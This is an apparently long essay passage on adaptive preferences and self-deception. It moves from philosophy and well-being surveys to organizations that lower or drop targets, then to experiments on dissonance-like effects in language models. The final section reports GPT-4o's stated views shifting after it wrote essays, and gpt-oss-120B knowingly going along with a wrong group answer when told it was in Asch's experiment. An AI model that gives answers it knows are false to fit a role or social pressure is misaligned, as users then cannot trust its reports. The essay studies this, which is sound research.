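The philosopher Donald Bruckner argues that many adaptive preferences are rational. People tend to like the food they grew up with and to want careers that are open to them, and few people think they should stop. In his view, an adaptive preference deserves the same respect as any other if the person would endorse it after reflection. People who adjusted their preferences without noticing and are glad they did can meet this standard, though their preferences look suspect on Elster's account.

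Bruckner's test works less well for people who have learned to think badly of themselves. A woman whose family always told her that girls do not deserve schooling may reflect on her lack of interest in school and approve of it. Requiring her to know everything about the alternatives would solve this, but then hardly anyone's preferences would pass the test. Bruckner accepts that his idea of reflection needs more work.

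Serene Khader doubts that most people in such situations have adapted in the way Elster describes. Drawing on interviews and fieldwork from development projects, she argues that many choices that look like acceptance are bargains under constraint. For example, a wife may eat last and least because her husband's goodwill is her only protection against losing her home. She would like more food, but keeping her home matters more to her. Khader still thinks such a choice can be bad for her, but giving her her own income may do more to change it than trying to raise her expectations.

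Some women may also turn down schooling because they feel inferior. Khader warns against assuming this because women in these situations often compare themselves with others in ways that show a clear sense of their own worth, as *The Irrationality of Adaptive Preferences* reports. A person can have low expectations in one part of her life and still think well of herself in other ways.

Onlookers may find it hard to recognise when someone accepts mistreatment because the alternatives are worse. *Adaptive Preferences* surveyed lay opinion about a woman who endures domestic violence. It contrasts theories that treat acceptance of abuse as a failure of reason or autonomy with theories that treat it as a possibly sound response to bad alternatives. Respondents often attributed adaptive attitudes to the woman. Their answers are evidence about how observers explain her behaviour, but only she could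 say whether she had stopped wanting to leave or had nowhere to go.

Elizabeth Barnes raises a different objection, based on disability. Many disabled people say they are content and would not choose to be otherwise, but others often dismiss this as adaptation. Barnes points out that nearly everyone adapts to the body they have. If a woman in a sexist society says she is happy to be a woman, few people would answer that she has merely got used to it. People treat disability as an exception because they already believe it makes life worse, which is the point in dispute. Calling disabled people's contentment adaptive is therefore no reason to dismiss it unless there is independent evidence that their lives are worse.

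Barnes's argument does not show that every contented person is right about her life. It also applies less easily to a lack of food or medicine, where there is plenty of other evidence of harm. The philosopher Dale Dorsey argues more generally that when an adaptive preference is bad, something other than adaptation makes it bad. If a hungry woman's contentment is a problem, for instance, the problem may just be that she is hungry. *The Irrationality of Adaptive Preferences* sets out to answer Dorsey's view.

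### Reported well-being after disability and in poverty

If people adapted completely, their satisfaction would fall when they became disabled and then return to its earlier level. In 1978 Philip Brickman, Dan Coates and Ronnie Janoff-Bulman interviewed people paralysed in accidents and found that they were less happy than a comparison group, but rated themselves above the middle of the scale. That difference and the lack of ratings from before the accidents make the study poor evidence that people adapt to almost anything, though many writers have cited it as proof.

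Later researchers used national surveys that follow the same people from year to year. In 2007 Richard Lucas examined people in Germany and Britain who became disabled while taking part in such surveys. He found that their satisfaction with life fell substantially and recovered little over the following years. A year later, Andrew Oswald and Nattavudh Powdthavee analysed British data and found that people regained some but not all of the lost satisfaction. The two studies differ on how much people adapt, but neither supports the idea that a serious change in someone's circumstances leaves their satisfaction unaffected.

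People in severe poverty also seem to adapt only in part. In 2001 Robert Biswas-Diener and Ed Diener reported on interviews in Calcutta with slum residents, sex workers and people living on the pavements. On average they were slightly dissatisfied with their lives as a whole, and less satisfied than a group of students in the city, but they were satisfied with many parts of their lives, including their families and friendships. People who had lowered all their wants to fit their options should not have been dissatisfied overall. Those interviewed seem instead to have valued what they had and still wanted more.

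All of these studies rely on people using the answer scale in the same way. Suppose a woman's feeling of satisfaction would measure 80 on some common scale before an injury and 50 after it. At first she takes 10 out of 10 to mean a feeling of 100, so her rating falls from 8 to 5. Some years later she takes 10 to mean the most satisfied that someone with her injury could be, which she puts at 70. Her rating is now 50 ÷ 70 × 10, or about 7, and a researcher would mistake the rise for a recovery, although her life, wants and feelings have not changed since the injury.

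Asking people about their moods as they occur removes some of the problem, because they do not have to judge their lives as a whole. In 2005 Jason Riis and colleagues had kidney patients on dialysis and healthy people record their moods on handheld computers several times a day for a week. The patients' moods were about as good as those of the healthy people, and much better than healthy people imagined. But the patients may have used the mood scale differently.

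Another remedy is to have everyone rate the lives of the same imaginary people from short descriptions. If a disabled woman rates one of these lives 8 and most other people rate it 6, she probably uses high numbers more freely, and researchers can adjust her other answers. This assumes that she applies the same standard to the imaginary people as to herself.

### Finding out whether an aim has changed

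Even an accurate satisfaction rating would not show what a person is aiming for. A farmer whose rating rises may be harvesting more, or may have decided that a smaller harvest is enough. To tell which, a researcher has to ask him more than once what he counts as a good harvest. If his answer changes, the researcher can look for clues to the reason in when it changed, whether it went up or down, and whether the change can be reversed.

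Interviews are better than ratings at uncovering reasons. A woman who eats last to avoid losing her home may explain this to someone she trusts, but a rating cannot show it. She may also give a stranger whatever answer seems safest, particularly if her husband is in the next room or the interviewer works for an organisation that hands out aid. If asked what she wanted twenty years ago, she has to rely on a memory that her later life may have altered, so her statement that she never wanted to go to school is weak evidence that she didn't want to at the time.

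Researchers would learn more from changing people's options than from asking them again what they want. If a free school opens nearby and women who had shown no interest start to enrol, some of them probably already wanted schooling but had no way to get it. Others may have come to want it only when it became possible. Interviews before the school opened could help separate the two groups.

Elster considered a policy of letting people try other ways of life without committing themselves, so that their eventual choices would be better informed. He worried that people who grew up moving between the city and the countryside every second year would know more about both but have less character of their own. For an adult with few options, the more serious obstacle is practical. The labourer who went to the city and back did so because of a drought and a factory closure, and most people as poor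 as she is cannot afford to give up a living to find out what they would prefer.

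## Records of organizations that changed their targets

Organizations often write down their aims with a number and a date, so a researcher can compare what they promised with what they later counted as success. By contrast, a villager who says she never wanted to go to school has probably left no record of what she wanted at the age of ten.

Suppose a hospital promises to treat and then discharge or admit 95 per cent of its emergency patients within four hours, but manages only 75 per cent. If its managers do not improve the service, they might:

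- lower the threshold, and call 75 per cent a good result
- change the measure, and report the average wait instead
- change the comparison group, and point to hospitals with longer waits
- drop the target silently, by leaving it out of the next annual report
- come to treat the measure as the aim, so that a patient who leaves after 3 hours and 59 minutes counts as well cared for, whatever treatment she received.

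Accounting researchers use the term surrogation for treating a measure as if it were the goal it stands for, which can happen even in a hospital that has never missed a target. Lowering the threshold or changing the measure or comparison group is goal reinterpretation if managers use the new standard to judge whether they kept the old promise. Silently dropping a target differs from goal disengagement because disengagement is open.

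### Aspiration levels that follow results

Organizations adjust their aspiration levels to their results much as individuals do. Richard Cyert and James March proposed in *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963) that firms also watch one another. In their model, a firm's goal for the coming period is a weighted average:

Gₜ = a₁Gₜ₋₁ + a₂Eₜ₋₁ + a₃Cₜ₋₁

G is the goal, E is what the firm achieved, C is what comparable firms achieved, and the three weights add up to 1. Suppose a firm sells 80,000 units every year, starts with a goal of 100,000, and uses weights of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2.

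| Thousands of units | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Goal, if comparable firms sell 90 | 100 | 90 | 86 |
| Goal, if comparable firms sell 65 | 100 | 85 | 79 |

If the firm compares itself with weaker rivals, it beats its goal in the third year without selling more. Cyert and March thought managers look for solutions when results fall short of the goal, so this firm's managers would stop looking even though sales had not improved.

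As with individuals, an organization's lower goal may reflect only lower expectations. The model describes how goals change but doesn't explain why managers pick one set of rivals over another.

### Favouring the measure that looks better

Most organizations track several measures of performance, which often conflict. In 2004 an interviewer asked Michael Eisner, the head of Disney, why the company should not replace its leadership, given its weak share price and a takeover threat. Eisner replied that Disney's balance sheet and cash flow had never been stronger.

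In *Reluctant to change*, Audia and Brion (2006) use this exchange to introduce two competing predictions. On Cyert and March's account, managers focus on their most important measure until it is satisfactory, and only then attend to the others. If managers want to think well of themselves, they would instead turn to a secondary measure when its results are good and the main measure's are bad.

In their experiment, 89 students played the manager of a radio station. They read that the station's share of all listeners was the most important measure and that the time each listener spent tuned in mattered less. Each measure had either risen well above the industry benchmark or fallen well below it. The students then decided how much of the programming to change.

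| Average share of programming changed | Listening time low | Listening time high |
|---|---|---|
| Audience share low | 56% | 38% |
| Audience share high | 31% | 21% |

Good listening time reduced change by 18 percentage points when audience share was low and by 10 points when it was high. Only the first reduction was statistically significant, and Audia and Brion conclude that students used the secondary measure only when it made their performance look better. But the two reductions were not reliably different, so the students may have given listening time similar weight in both cases.

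Other results from the experiment support the self-enhancement account better. When asked which measure mattered more to their own assessment, 71 per cent of students with low audience share and high listening time gave listening time more importance than the industry did, compared with 50 per cent of the others. Among students with low share, good listening time reduced change by 25 points for those who rated themselves well above their peers and by 8 points for the rest, though these groups had only 9 to 12 students each.

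Audia and Brion also studied eight American makers of hard disk drives. They judged revenue growth to be the main measure of performance and profitability the secondary one. When revenue growth was worse than the year before, firms with improved profits introduced fewer new products than firms with worse profits. The paper reports a gap of 35 per cent, although its coefficient corresponds to about 30. When growth had improved, profitability made no reliable difference. Again, the estimates are too imprecise to show that profitability mattered more in one case than in the other, and a firm with rising profits may have less need for new products.

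Alexander Jordan and Pino Audia developed the idea into a theory in 2012. They argued that poor results can put decision makers into either a problem-solving or a self-enhancing frame of mind. In a self-enhancing frame of mind, people may give more priority to goals they have met, describe a goal more abstractly so that more things count as reaching it, or imagine how much worse things could have been. The chemistry student makes her goal more abstract when she changes it from "get 80" to "learn chemistry". Their paper is theoretical and does not measure how often managers respond in this way.

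*Self-Assessment, Self-Enhancement, and the Choice of Comparison Organizations for Evaluating Organizational Performance* (Audia, Brion and Greve, 2015) reports a later experiment in which people more often compared their organization with weaker and less similar ones after poor results. People who made such comparisons were less likely to see failure or to change anything. A summary by IESE, a business school, adds that most participants still preferred accurate comparisons and that participants did not have to report their evaluations to an audience. They therefore had little reason to try to impress others, so the experiment is some of the better evidence that people in organizations mislead themselves.

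Audia and Brion cite a 1999 study of how company boards justify what they pay chief executives. Boards usually compared their company with others in its industry, but they looked outside the industry more often when their company had done badly or the chief executive's pay was high. The outside companies tended to be weaker performers. The boards may have believed these comparisons were fair, or they may have chosen them to satisfy shareholders.

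### Treating the measure as the aim

A company that wants satisfied customers may measure satisfaction with a survey. Surrogation occurs when its managers come to treat a higher survey score as the same thing as more satisfied customers.

*Lost in Translation* (Choi, Hecht and Tayler, 2012) reports two experiments in which people surrogated more when their pay depended on a single measure of a strategic aim than when it depended on several. Managers with several measures may be more likely to remember that none of them is the aim itself. However, Audia and Brion expect that more measures also give managers more chances to find one that looks good, so using several to reduce surrogation could make selective reporting easier.

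Choi, Hecht and Tayler (2013), in *Strategy Selection, Surrogation, and Strategic Performance Measurement Systems*, found that people surrogated less when they had helped to select the strategy. Akinyele (2019), in *The Effects of Incentive Systems and Organizational Culture on Strategy Surrogation*, reports that taking part in discussions without having a say in the choice did not reliably reduce surrogation. In Akinyele's own experiment, 80 people recruited online surrogated more under performance pay than under fixed pay. It made no difference whether the imaginary company valued control or flexibility.

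Surrogation does not require a wish to avoid failure. *An fMRI Investigation of the Neurocognitive Processing of Measures and Strategic Objectives* reports a brain-imaging experiment in which people who took longer to respond and showed more brain activity surrogated less. This suggests that people surrogate as a mental shortcut, because a survey score is easier to think about than customer satisfaction.

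Deliberate gaming is also easy to mistake for surrogation. Akinyele gives the example of lecturers who raise grades to get better teaching evaluations. A lecturer who does this may know that her teaching has not improved. Thomas Locker and Suzanne Mason found in 2005 that patients' departures from English emergency departments bunched in the last twenty minutes before the four-hour limit. The staff were clearly responding to the target, but the bunching does not show that they equated leaving on time with good care.

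### Passing scores in American schools

Each American state tests its pupils and sets its own "cut score", the lowest score that counts as proficient. If a state lowers its cut score, more pupils pass even if nobody has learned more. Pupils in every state also sit a federal test, the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), whose standards have stayed the same since the early 1990s.

Yee and Cramer (2026), in *Mapping State Proficiency Standards Onto the NAEP Scales*, explain how federal researchers use NAEP to compare states' standards. Suppose 70 per cent of a state's pupils pass the state test, and the top 70 per cent of its pupils on NAEP score 241 or more. The state's standard is then equivalent to about 241 on NAEP. If the state lowers its cut score and 80 per cent of equally able pupils pass, the equivalent falls to the score that the top 80 per cent reached on NAEP. These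 estimates can change even if a state keeps the same standard, for example because teachers cover different material.

States have raised their standards as well as lowered them. Yee and Cramer found that more states set their fourth-grade reading standard at or above NAEP's "Basic" level in 2022 than in 2013. FutureEd's *The New NAEP Scores Highlight a Standards Gap in Many States* lists states that then lowered their standards and reported large gains in fourth- or eighth-grade maths between 2022 and 2024, including 22 percentage points in Wisconsin, 19 in Alaska, 17 in New York and 8 in Oklahoma. Most of Wisconsin's NAEP results fell over the same period, as did half of New York's. Massachusetts kept its standards, and the share of its fourth-graders who passed in reading fell from 52 per cent in 2019 to 36 per cent in 2024.

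Oklahoma is the clearest case of concealment. In 2024 officials announced that the share of fourth-graders proficient in reading had risen by 24 points in two years, but did not reveal that the state had lowered its standards. State records later showed that without the change, results would have been the same as in 2023 or slightly lower. In May 2025 a state commission voted unanimously to restore the standard used from 2017 to 2023 (Martinez-Keel, 2025, *Oklahoma board raises rigor to restore ‘truth and transparency’ to student testing*). Scores then appeared to drop sharply, but Palmer of the news organization Oklahoma Watch explained that pupils had not learned less.

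In Wisconsin, the state superintendent, Jill Underly, started the change and wanted standards closer to those of other states. *Testing Our Patience* (2024), a report by the Institute for Reforming Government, a conservative advocacy group, includes public records showing that staff gave decision-makers information based on 50 or 55 per cent of pupils being proficient, up from about 40 per cent in 2023. The decision-makers therefore knew roughly how much better the results would look.

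Illinois lowered its proficiency cut-offs for reading and maths in August 2025 and applied the new ones to tests pupils had taken that spring. The state board expected the change to raise proficiency by 12 points in reading and 10 in maths, according to the Illinois Policy Institute's *Virginia raises bar for students while Illinois hides struggles*, which criticizes the decision. The state announced the change openly, but Chalkbeat's *Illinois proposes lowering scores students need to be deemed proficient* (2025) reports that it decided not to publish results under the old cut-offs. In Chicago, reading proficiency rose from about 31 to 40.6 per cent and maths from 18 to 26.2 per cent, according to Chalkbeat's *Illinois standardized test scores show growth with new benchmarks* (2025). Without results under the old cut-offs, parents cannot tell how much of this rise, if any, came from better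 learning.

Illinois also gave a serious reason. Its superintendent said the old standard had classed many college-ready students as not ready, and officials argued that it was among the strictest in the country. The federal comparison partly supports them. The National Center for Education Statistics's *2024 preliminary findings* places the old Illinois maths standards at NAEP's "Proficient" level in both grades, and most states' standards at the lower "Basic" level. In reading, Illinois was in the Basic range with most other states. According to Chalkbeat's *Illinois lowers state test proficiency cut scores in math, English language arts* (2025), the board also raised the cut score for science, which it would not have done if it had only wanted results to look better.

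Other explanations are more technical. Empire Center's *As math and reading proficiency went up cut scores went down* reports that New York officials have said they adjust cut scores because some years' questions are harder. If this year's test is harder, 28 correct answers may show as much knowledge as 30 did last year. Revising standards is also routine, according to Route Fifty's *Responding to post-pandemic norms, more states are lowering test standards* (2024).

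Cyert and March's model would predict Wisconsin's wish to match other states, since in that model peers' results help set the goal. After their changes, Wisconsin, Oklahoma, New York and Alaska all had standards in the Basic range wherever NCES could map them. But that range is wide, running from 208 to 238 in fourth-grade reading, so a state could lower its standard considerably and still be in the same range as most others.

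### Emissions targets that expired in 2020

Companies can also stop mentioning a target. Jiang, Kim and Lu (2025), in *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes*, followed 1,041 companies that had promised to cut their greenhouse gas emissions by 2020. The companies had reported their targets and progress to CDP, an organization that collects environmental data.

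By their own reports, 633 companies (61 per cent) met their targets and 88 (8 per cent) failed. The other 320 (31 per cent) stopped reporting on their targets before the final results were due, although they had not yet met them and still reported to CDP on other matters. Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025) gives the example of Finnair, the Finnish airline, whose financial statements in 2020 did not mention its target for that year but set new ones for 2025 and 2045.

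Among the companies that reported a final result, 88 per cent had met their targets. Jiang and colleagues used disclosed emissions to work out the results of the missing targets that covered a company's total emissions, and found that 63 per cent would have failed. If the same share of all 320 missing targets failed, the true success rate would be about 72 per cent.

The companies that stopped reporting on their targets had often been behind schedule in earlier years, so many of them probably expected to fail. But more than a third of the unreported targets that Jiang and colleagues could check would have been met, and some companies had replaced theirs with more ambitious ones for later years. As a group, the companies that stopped reporting cut their emissions about as much as those that met their targets. Only 15 per cent of the companies that stopped reporting did so in 2020, so the pandemic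 explains little of the pattern.

Companies had little reason to admit failure. Jiang and colleagues found sustainability reports for 78 of the 88 companies that failed, and only 26 of the 78 acknowledged the failure in their reports. The media covered three of the failures, all at companies that had admitted them. Shares in two of the three, Kraft Heinz and FedEx, did 4 to 6 per cent worse than expected around the time of the coverage, though two cases are too few to show that the coverage was the cause. On average, failing had no measurable effect on a company's share price or environmental ratings, whereas announcing a target had improved its ratings.

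### Outcomes in clinical trials

Before a clinical trial begins, researchers usually register which outcomes they will measure and which is the main, or primary, one. This commits them publicly to a standard before they know the results. The commitment matters because, by the usual statistical test, a useless drug has about a 5 per cent chance of appearing to work on any one outcome. If researchers test 20 unrelated outcomes, the chance that at least one looks positive is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 per cent.

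In the COMPare project, Ben Goldacre and colleagues checked every trial published over six weeks in 2015 in five leading medical journals. They compared each of the 67 papers with the trial's protocol, or with its registry entry if no protocol from before the trial was public. On average, papers correctly reported 76 per cent of the planned primary outcomes and 55 per cent of the secondary ones, and added 5.4 new outcomes without saying so. The team wrote to the journals about 58 of the trials, and the journals published 23 of the letters.

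Some editors and researchers objected that registry entries are often incomplete and that trial teams had made some of the changes before seeing any results. COMPare could find a pre-trial protocol for only 29 of the 67 trials. A mismatch therefore shows that the paper did not explain a change, but it does not show when the researchers made it.

Researchers may have good reasons to change an outcome. Early in 2020, statisticians on an American trial of the drug remdesivir proposed replacing its primary outcome, patients' condition on day 15, with the time patients took to recover. They did so because evidence from outside the trial suggested that COVID-19 could last longer than doctors had thought. They did not know which patients had received the drug or how they had fared, and the published paper disclosed the change. Patients given remdesivir also did better on the original measure.

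In 2004, An-Wen Chan and colleagues compared the protocols and publications of 102 Danish trials and found that researchers were more likely to report an outcome fully if it was statistically significant. When asked whether they had left out any outcomes, 42 of the 49 researchers who replied said no, although the documents showed that they had. Some may have lied or forgotten, and others may have come to believe that they had only ever cared about the outcomes they published.

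### England's four-hour emergency target

In 2000 the British government promised that by the end of 2004 nobody would spend more than four hours in an English emergency department. It then set the target at 98 per cent, because some patients need longer for medical reasons. In 2010 a new government lowered it to 95 per cent, arguing that the target had no clinical justification. Hospitals were close to 98 per cent at the time, so the change was not a response to a failing service.

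Hospitals in England were supposed to admit, transfer or discharge 95 per cent of emergency patients within four hours of arrival. They last did so in July 2015. Four years later, NHS England, which runs the health service, began testing average waiting times as a replacement measure. It argued that the four-hour limit treated minor and serious cases alike and gave hospitals little reason to hurry once a patient had passed it. Fourteen hospital trusts took part and stopped publishing four-hour figures until 2023. The government did not adopt the new measure.

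In December 2022 about 65 per cent of patients left A&E within four hours, the lowest figure on record. The next month, the government and NHS England set an interim target of 76 per cent for March 2024, and hospitals reached 74 per cent. The target for March 2025 was 78 per cent, and they reached 75 per cent. NHS England then set targets of 78 per cent again for March 2026 and 82 per cent for March 2027.

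Officials lowered the targets after seeing bad results, but they did so openly, described the new levels as steps towards recovery and formally kept the standard that 95 per cent of patients should wait no longer than four hours. They acted like a student who admits that she missed her target of 80 and says she will aim for 65 next time. The interim targets could still change what people consider normal. A hospital that reaches 78 per cent meets its target even though more than a fifth of its patients wait longer than four hours, and a manager who started work in 2023 has never seen the health service meet the old standard.

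### Why records rarely reveal self-deception

A changed target doesn't show whether the people who changed it deceived themselves. An official who knows that pupils haven't learned more may lower the passing score because she expects voters to reward higher pass rates. Managers may keep quiet about a missed emissions target because they know that admitting it attracts attention. In both cases the target moves in the flattering direction soon after bad results, just as it would if they had persuaded themselves that the new standard was the right one.

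Selection can produce the same pattern even if the people who set the new standards do not care how the results look. Suppose 100 agencies each revise one standard for technical reasons, and half of the revisions make results look better and half make them look worse. Each year, public complaints lead agencies to withdraw 40 per cent of the remaining unflattering revisions but only 10 per cent of the flattering ones. After three years, about 36 flattering revisions and 11 unflattering ones remain. A researcher who looked only at the surviving revisions would find that 77 per cent were flattering, and might wrongly conclude that the agencies had set out to make themselves look good.

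People in an organization also know different things. In Wisconsin, staff had projected the new pass rates, but according to the Institute for Reforming Government, the superintendent who started the change struggled to interpret what the new standards implied. One person can knowingly design a flattering measure while another sincerely announces the improvement.

Private records can reveal more than published targets about whether managers believe their own figures. Managers who keep tracking the old measure internally and budget around it have not deceived themselves about how they are doing, while those who budget around the flattering figure and later lose money as a result probably believed it. Oklahoma's records showed how pupils would have scored in 2024 under the old standard, but not whether the officials who announced the gains had looked at that comparison.

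## Tests of dissonance effects in language models

Researchers can start a language model hundreds of times from the same point, change or hide one sentence of what it reads, and compare the answers. This lets them approximate an experiment that is impossible with people, such as sending an official back to the week before the test results arrived and asking her what a fair passing score would be.

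### Where a model could have learned to rationalize

Developers train a language model on huge amounts of text, much of it from the internet, by having it predict each word from the words before it. After each prediction, the training software slightly adjusts the numbers inside the model to make the right word more probable. *Language models and psychological sciences* describes the result as a statistical model of the relationships between words and phrases. To answer a question, the model calculates how probable each possible next word is, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. Its context window, the text it can draw on at that moment, includes the user's messages and the model's own earlier answers.

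Human writing contains many rationalizations. People defend expensive purchases in product reviews, explain on forums that they never wanted the job they failed to get, and retell Aesop's fable of the fox and the grapes. A model that predicts such text well has to learn how people talk after a disappointment.

Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, points out that language models are strange test subjects because their training text describes the experiments researchers run on them, along with the expected results. A model may therefore answer like a participant in a dissonance experiment either because people talk that way or because psychologists have written that they do. Researchers can best tell these explanations apart in cases where the textbooks are wrong about people.

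### GPT-4o writes about Putin

In *Kernels of Selfhood*, Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025) adapted the induced-compliance experiment for OpenAI's GPT-4o. In their first study, they had the model write 50 essays in favour of Vladimir Putin, 50 against him, and 50 about the normal distribution for comparison. They told it that it could choose which kind of essay to write, but that one kind would be more useful to them. They then said they were moving on to an unrelated task, and asked for its true perceptions of Putin, not an answer based on the essay. The model rated his leadership, his effect on Russia, his economic record and his vision on seven-point scales.

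Even so, the ratings were higher after a positive essay (d = 2.16) and lower after a negative one (d = 1.80) than after an essay about the normal distribution.

The second study had 900 runs. In half of them, the researchers again told the model that it could choose, and in the other half they ordered it to write a particular essay. The table gives the average rating of Putin, in standard deviations from the average of all the runs.

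| Essay | Ordered to write | Told it could choose |
|---|---|---|
| For Putin | 0.85 | 1.24 |
| Unrelated topic | −0.10 | 0.01 |
| Against Putin | −0.91 | −1.08 |

Offering a choice made the ratings more positive after a positive essay (d = 0.98) and more negative after a negative one (d = 0.25). The smaller effect was not statistically significant in the model's numerical ratings alone (p = 0.07), but it was when the researchers also took account of how the model described its views in words. The offer of a choice also raised ratings by about 0.1 after an unrelated essay, which exaggerates the effect for positive essays and hides part of it for negative ones. After subtracting this general rise, the choice raised ratings by about 0.29 after a positive essay and lowered them by about 0.27 after a negative one.

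About three quarters of the gap between the ratings after positive and negative essays did not depend on choice. The gap was 1.76 when the researchers gave orders and 2.32 when they offered a choice.

Lehr and colleagues note that their effects are much larger than those in human experiments. The comparison is misleading, because a modest change in ratings can produce a very large d when individual results vary little, and runs of a single model probably vary much less than people do. A shift of half a point on a seven-point scale gives d = 2 if the standard deviation is 0.25, but only d = 0.4 if it is 1.25.

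Having a choice might have affected the model's later answers by leading it to write better essays. To check this, Lehr and colleagues had another language model, Claude 3.5, score 600 of the essays for quality and for how positive they were about Putin. Adjusting for these scores barely changed the effect of choice.

The Harvard Gazette's *Can AI be as irrational as we are?* (2025) presented the result as a sign that AI can be as irrational as people. Lehr and colleagues concluded that GPT-4o has a "functional analog" of a human sense of self, because the theories they draw on attribute the effect of choice to how people see themselves. They added that the model was most likely mimicking people, and that their results do not show that it is conscious or feels discomfort.

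### Whether earlier text explains the ratings

A simpler explanation is that a language model tends to continue a text in the way it began, so an essay praising Putin makes further praise more probable. Lehr and colleagues accepted that this could explain the shift in the runs without a choice, but argued that it could not explain the effect of choice, since the model had an essay in its context window in both cases.

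Cummins, Elson and Hussey (2025), in *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*, repeated the first study three times, but had the model write the essay in some conversations and the user supply it in others. The ratings shifted toward the essay's position in both cases. The shift appeared in the ordinary chat window, through a direct connection to the model, and when the researchers put the whole exchange into one message with labels showing who had written what. Dissonance cannot explain the shift in the conversations where the user supplied the essay, because the model had done nothing that it might need to justify.

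This is good evidence about the main effect of the essays, but Cummins and colleagues did not repeat the comparison between choosing and following orders. Instead, they argued that small changes in the wording or format of a request can alter a model's output a great deal, often unexpectedly, and that nothing in the original study shows that the effect of choice is different. They also argued that everything a model writes depends on its context window, so attributing a result to the context is compatible with other explanations.

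Their second point somewhat weakens their own objection. If every effect comes from the context window, showing that the context matters does not reveal which pattern the model has learned. Their point about wording is easier to test. Researchers could write twenty versions of the choice and of the order, and check whether the choice strengthens the essay's effect in nearly all of them. If it did, the result would be unlikely to come from an accident of phrasing.

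In their *Reply to Cummins et al* (2025), Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues answered that they had claimed only that GPT-4o mimics human dissonance, and offered new data that they say invalidate their critics' evidence. The two sides also use the word "dissonance" differently. For Lehr and colleagues, a model shows dissonance if its answers follow the human pattern. If dissonance is a discomfort, as Festinger thought, a model's ratings of Putin cannot show that the model has it.

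### People, or the literature about people

Lehr and colleagues considered the effect of choice the most humanlike part of their results and the shift without choice unusual for people. But the largest human experiment, by Vaidis and colleagues in 39 laboratories, found no effect of choice. Eddie Harmon-Jones, a co-author of Lehr's, is among the critics who think that experiment did not restrict people's freedom enough. If the experiment is right, GPT-4o showed an effect that textbooks describe but people do not reliably show, which would suggest that the model was reproducing the literature.

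The model could also have learned the effect of choice from ordinary text rather than from psychologists' writing, because people who volunteer to argue for something are more likely to believe it. Suppose 20 per cent of writers admire Putin. If everyone has to write an essay praising him, admirers write 20 per cent of the essays. If writers can refuse, and 90 per cent of admirers but only 30 per cent of the others agree, admirers write 43 per cent. A program that predicts how the writer of such an essay would rate Putin should therefore predict a higher rating when the writer had a choice, even if no writer changed her mind. By the same reasoning, it should predict a lower rating when the writer chose to attack him, which fits the nearly equal effects in both directions.

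Researchers could test this explanation by telling a model that another writer either chose to praise Putin or had to, and asking it to predict that writer's opinion of him. If choice changed these predictions about as much as it changed the model's own ratings, there would be little reason to think that the model has anything like a self to protect.

### Whether reports of a bias can produce it

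Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026), in *Mimicry Without Understanding*, studied how accounts of human behaviour affect a model's decisions. Their main example was loss aversion, the tendency to give losses more weight than equal gains. They offered GPT-4o coin tosses in which it could win $6 or lose a smaller or larger amount, and estimated its loss aversion from the tosses it turned down. For example, a model that accepts a possible loss of $4 but refuses one of $5 gets a score halfway between 6 ÷ 4 and 6 ÷ 5, or 1.35. A score of 1 means it weighs losses and gains equally.

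Before offering the tosses, the researchers showed the model a paper on loss aversion in people, or no paper at all.

| What GPT-4o read first | Loss aversion reported in people | GPT-4o's own score |
|---|---|---|
| No paper | – | 1.09 |
| Abstract reporting strong loss aversion | 1.96 | 1.79 |
| Abstract reporting almost none | 1.07 | 1.04 |

The effect was smaller but still clear when the model read the full papers, with scores of 1.52 and 1.08. Qwen, a Chinese model, changed much less after reading the abstracts (1.17 and 1.05). Yechiam and Tarabeih find it striking that a paper describing loss aversion as a bias made the models more biased.

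However, the researchers had told the models to answer using only the information provided, so a model that followed the paper may simply have been obeying instructions. In another study that avoids this problem, they described an invented experiment in which people either avoided losses or took risks for gains, and then offered the models the same tosses. Both models shifted towards whatever the people had supposedly done, by about as much when the experiment had 43 participants as when it had 10,583.

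In all of these studies, the account of human behaviour was in the context window. A paper in the training data is only one of an enormous number of documents, so its influence may be much weaker. Researchers could still use the same method to study dissonance. They could show a model either an old study that found an effect of choice or the results from the 39 laboratories, then run the essay experiment. If the effect of choice grew after the first and vanished after the second, that would at least show that the model's behaviour can follow the published findings.

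### Naming the experiment

Bose tested more directly whether models act out famous experiments. In Solomon Asch's studies of conformity, people judged which of several lines matched another in length, after hearing a group of the experimenter's assistants give the same wrong answer. About a third went along with the group. Bose gave language models a written version of the task, in which five scripted participants answered wrongly before the model's turn. In the instructions, Bose described it as a group task in some runs and as a replication of Asch's experiment in others.

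OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B never followed the group unless the instructions named the experiment, in which case it did so 83.3 per cent of the time. In some of these runs it wrote the correct answer and then said it would go with the group, so it had not misjudged the lines. When Bose replaced the lines with invented symbols, naming the experiment raised conformity from zero to only 39.2 per cent. Two of Meta's Llama models hardly ever conformed with either set of instructions.

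In the runs that named the experiment, gpt-oss-120B seems to have played the part of a participant, although those runs alone could suggest that it gives in to social pressure. Bose cautions that telling a model it is in a conformity experiment may act as a hint to conform, even if the model has not recognized the experiment in any deeper sense. Giving some runs the wrong name would help distinguish a response to the hint from recognition of the experiment, but Bose has not yet done this.

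Lehr and colleagues did not tell GPT-4o what kind of experiment it was in, but they used the standard wording from human dissonance studies, which might have been enough of a cue. Bose's results count slightly against this, since the textbook version of Asch's task produced no conformity when the task was not named. But Bose used a different model and did not test dissonance.

The test closest to rationalization concerned sunk costs. People often continue with a failing project because they have already spent money on it, as Bob did when he drove through the snow to use his basketball ticket. In the human studies that Bose used for comparison, earlier spending made people about 35 percentage points more likely to continue. In gpt-oss-120B, the effect was zero in nine of the twelve versions of the test and less than 2 points in the other three, whether or not the instructions named the bias.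 Bose cites Pagliaro's study of eight models, which also found weak or negligible effects.

Sunk costs are as much a textbook topic as conformity, so models do not reproduce every bias they have read about. But Bose also explicitly described the projects as having poor prospects and being cheaper to stop. People who want to justify an earlier decision need a plausible reason to go on, and these descriptions provided little basis for one. A project with an uncertain future would be a better test of whether a model defends its past choices.

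### Sticking to an earlier answer

Dissonance researchers would like to know how a person would have judged something if she had made the same choice but did not remember it. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, could create this condition with language models, because a model has access to what it said earlier only if that text is in its context window.

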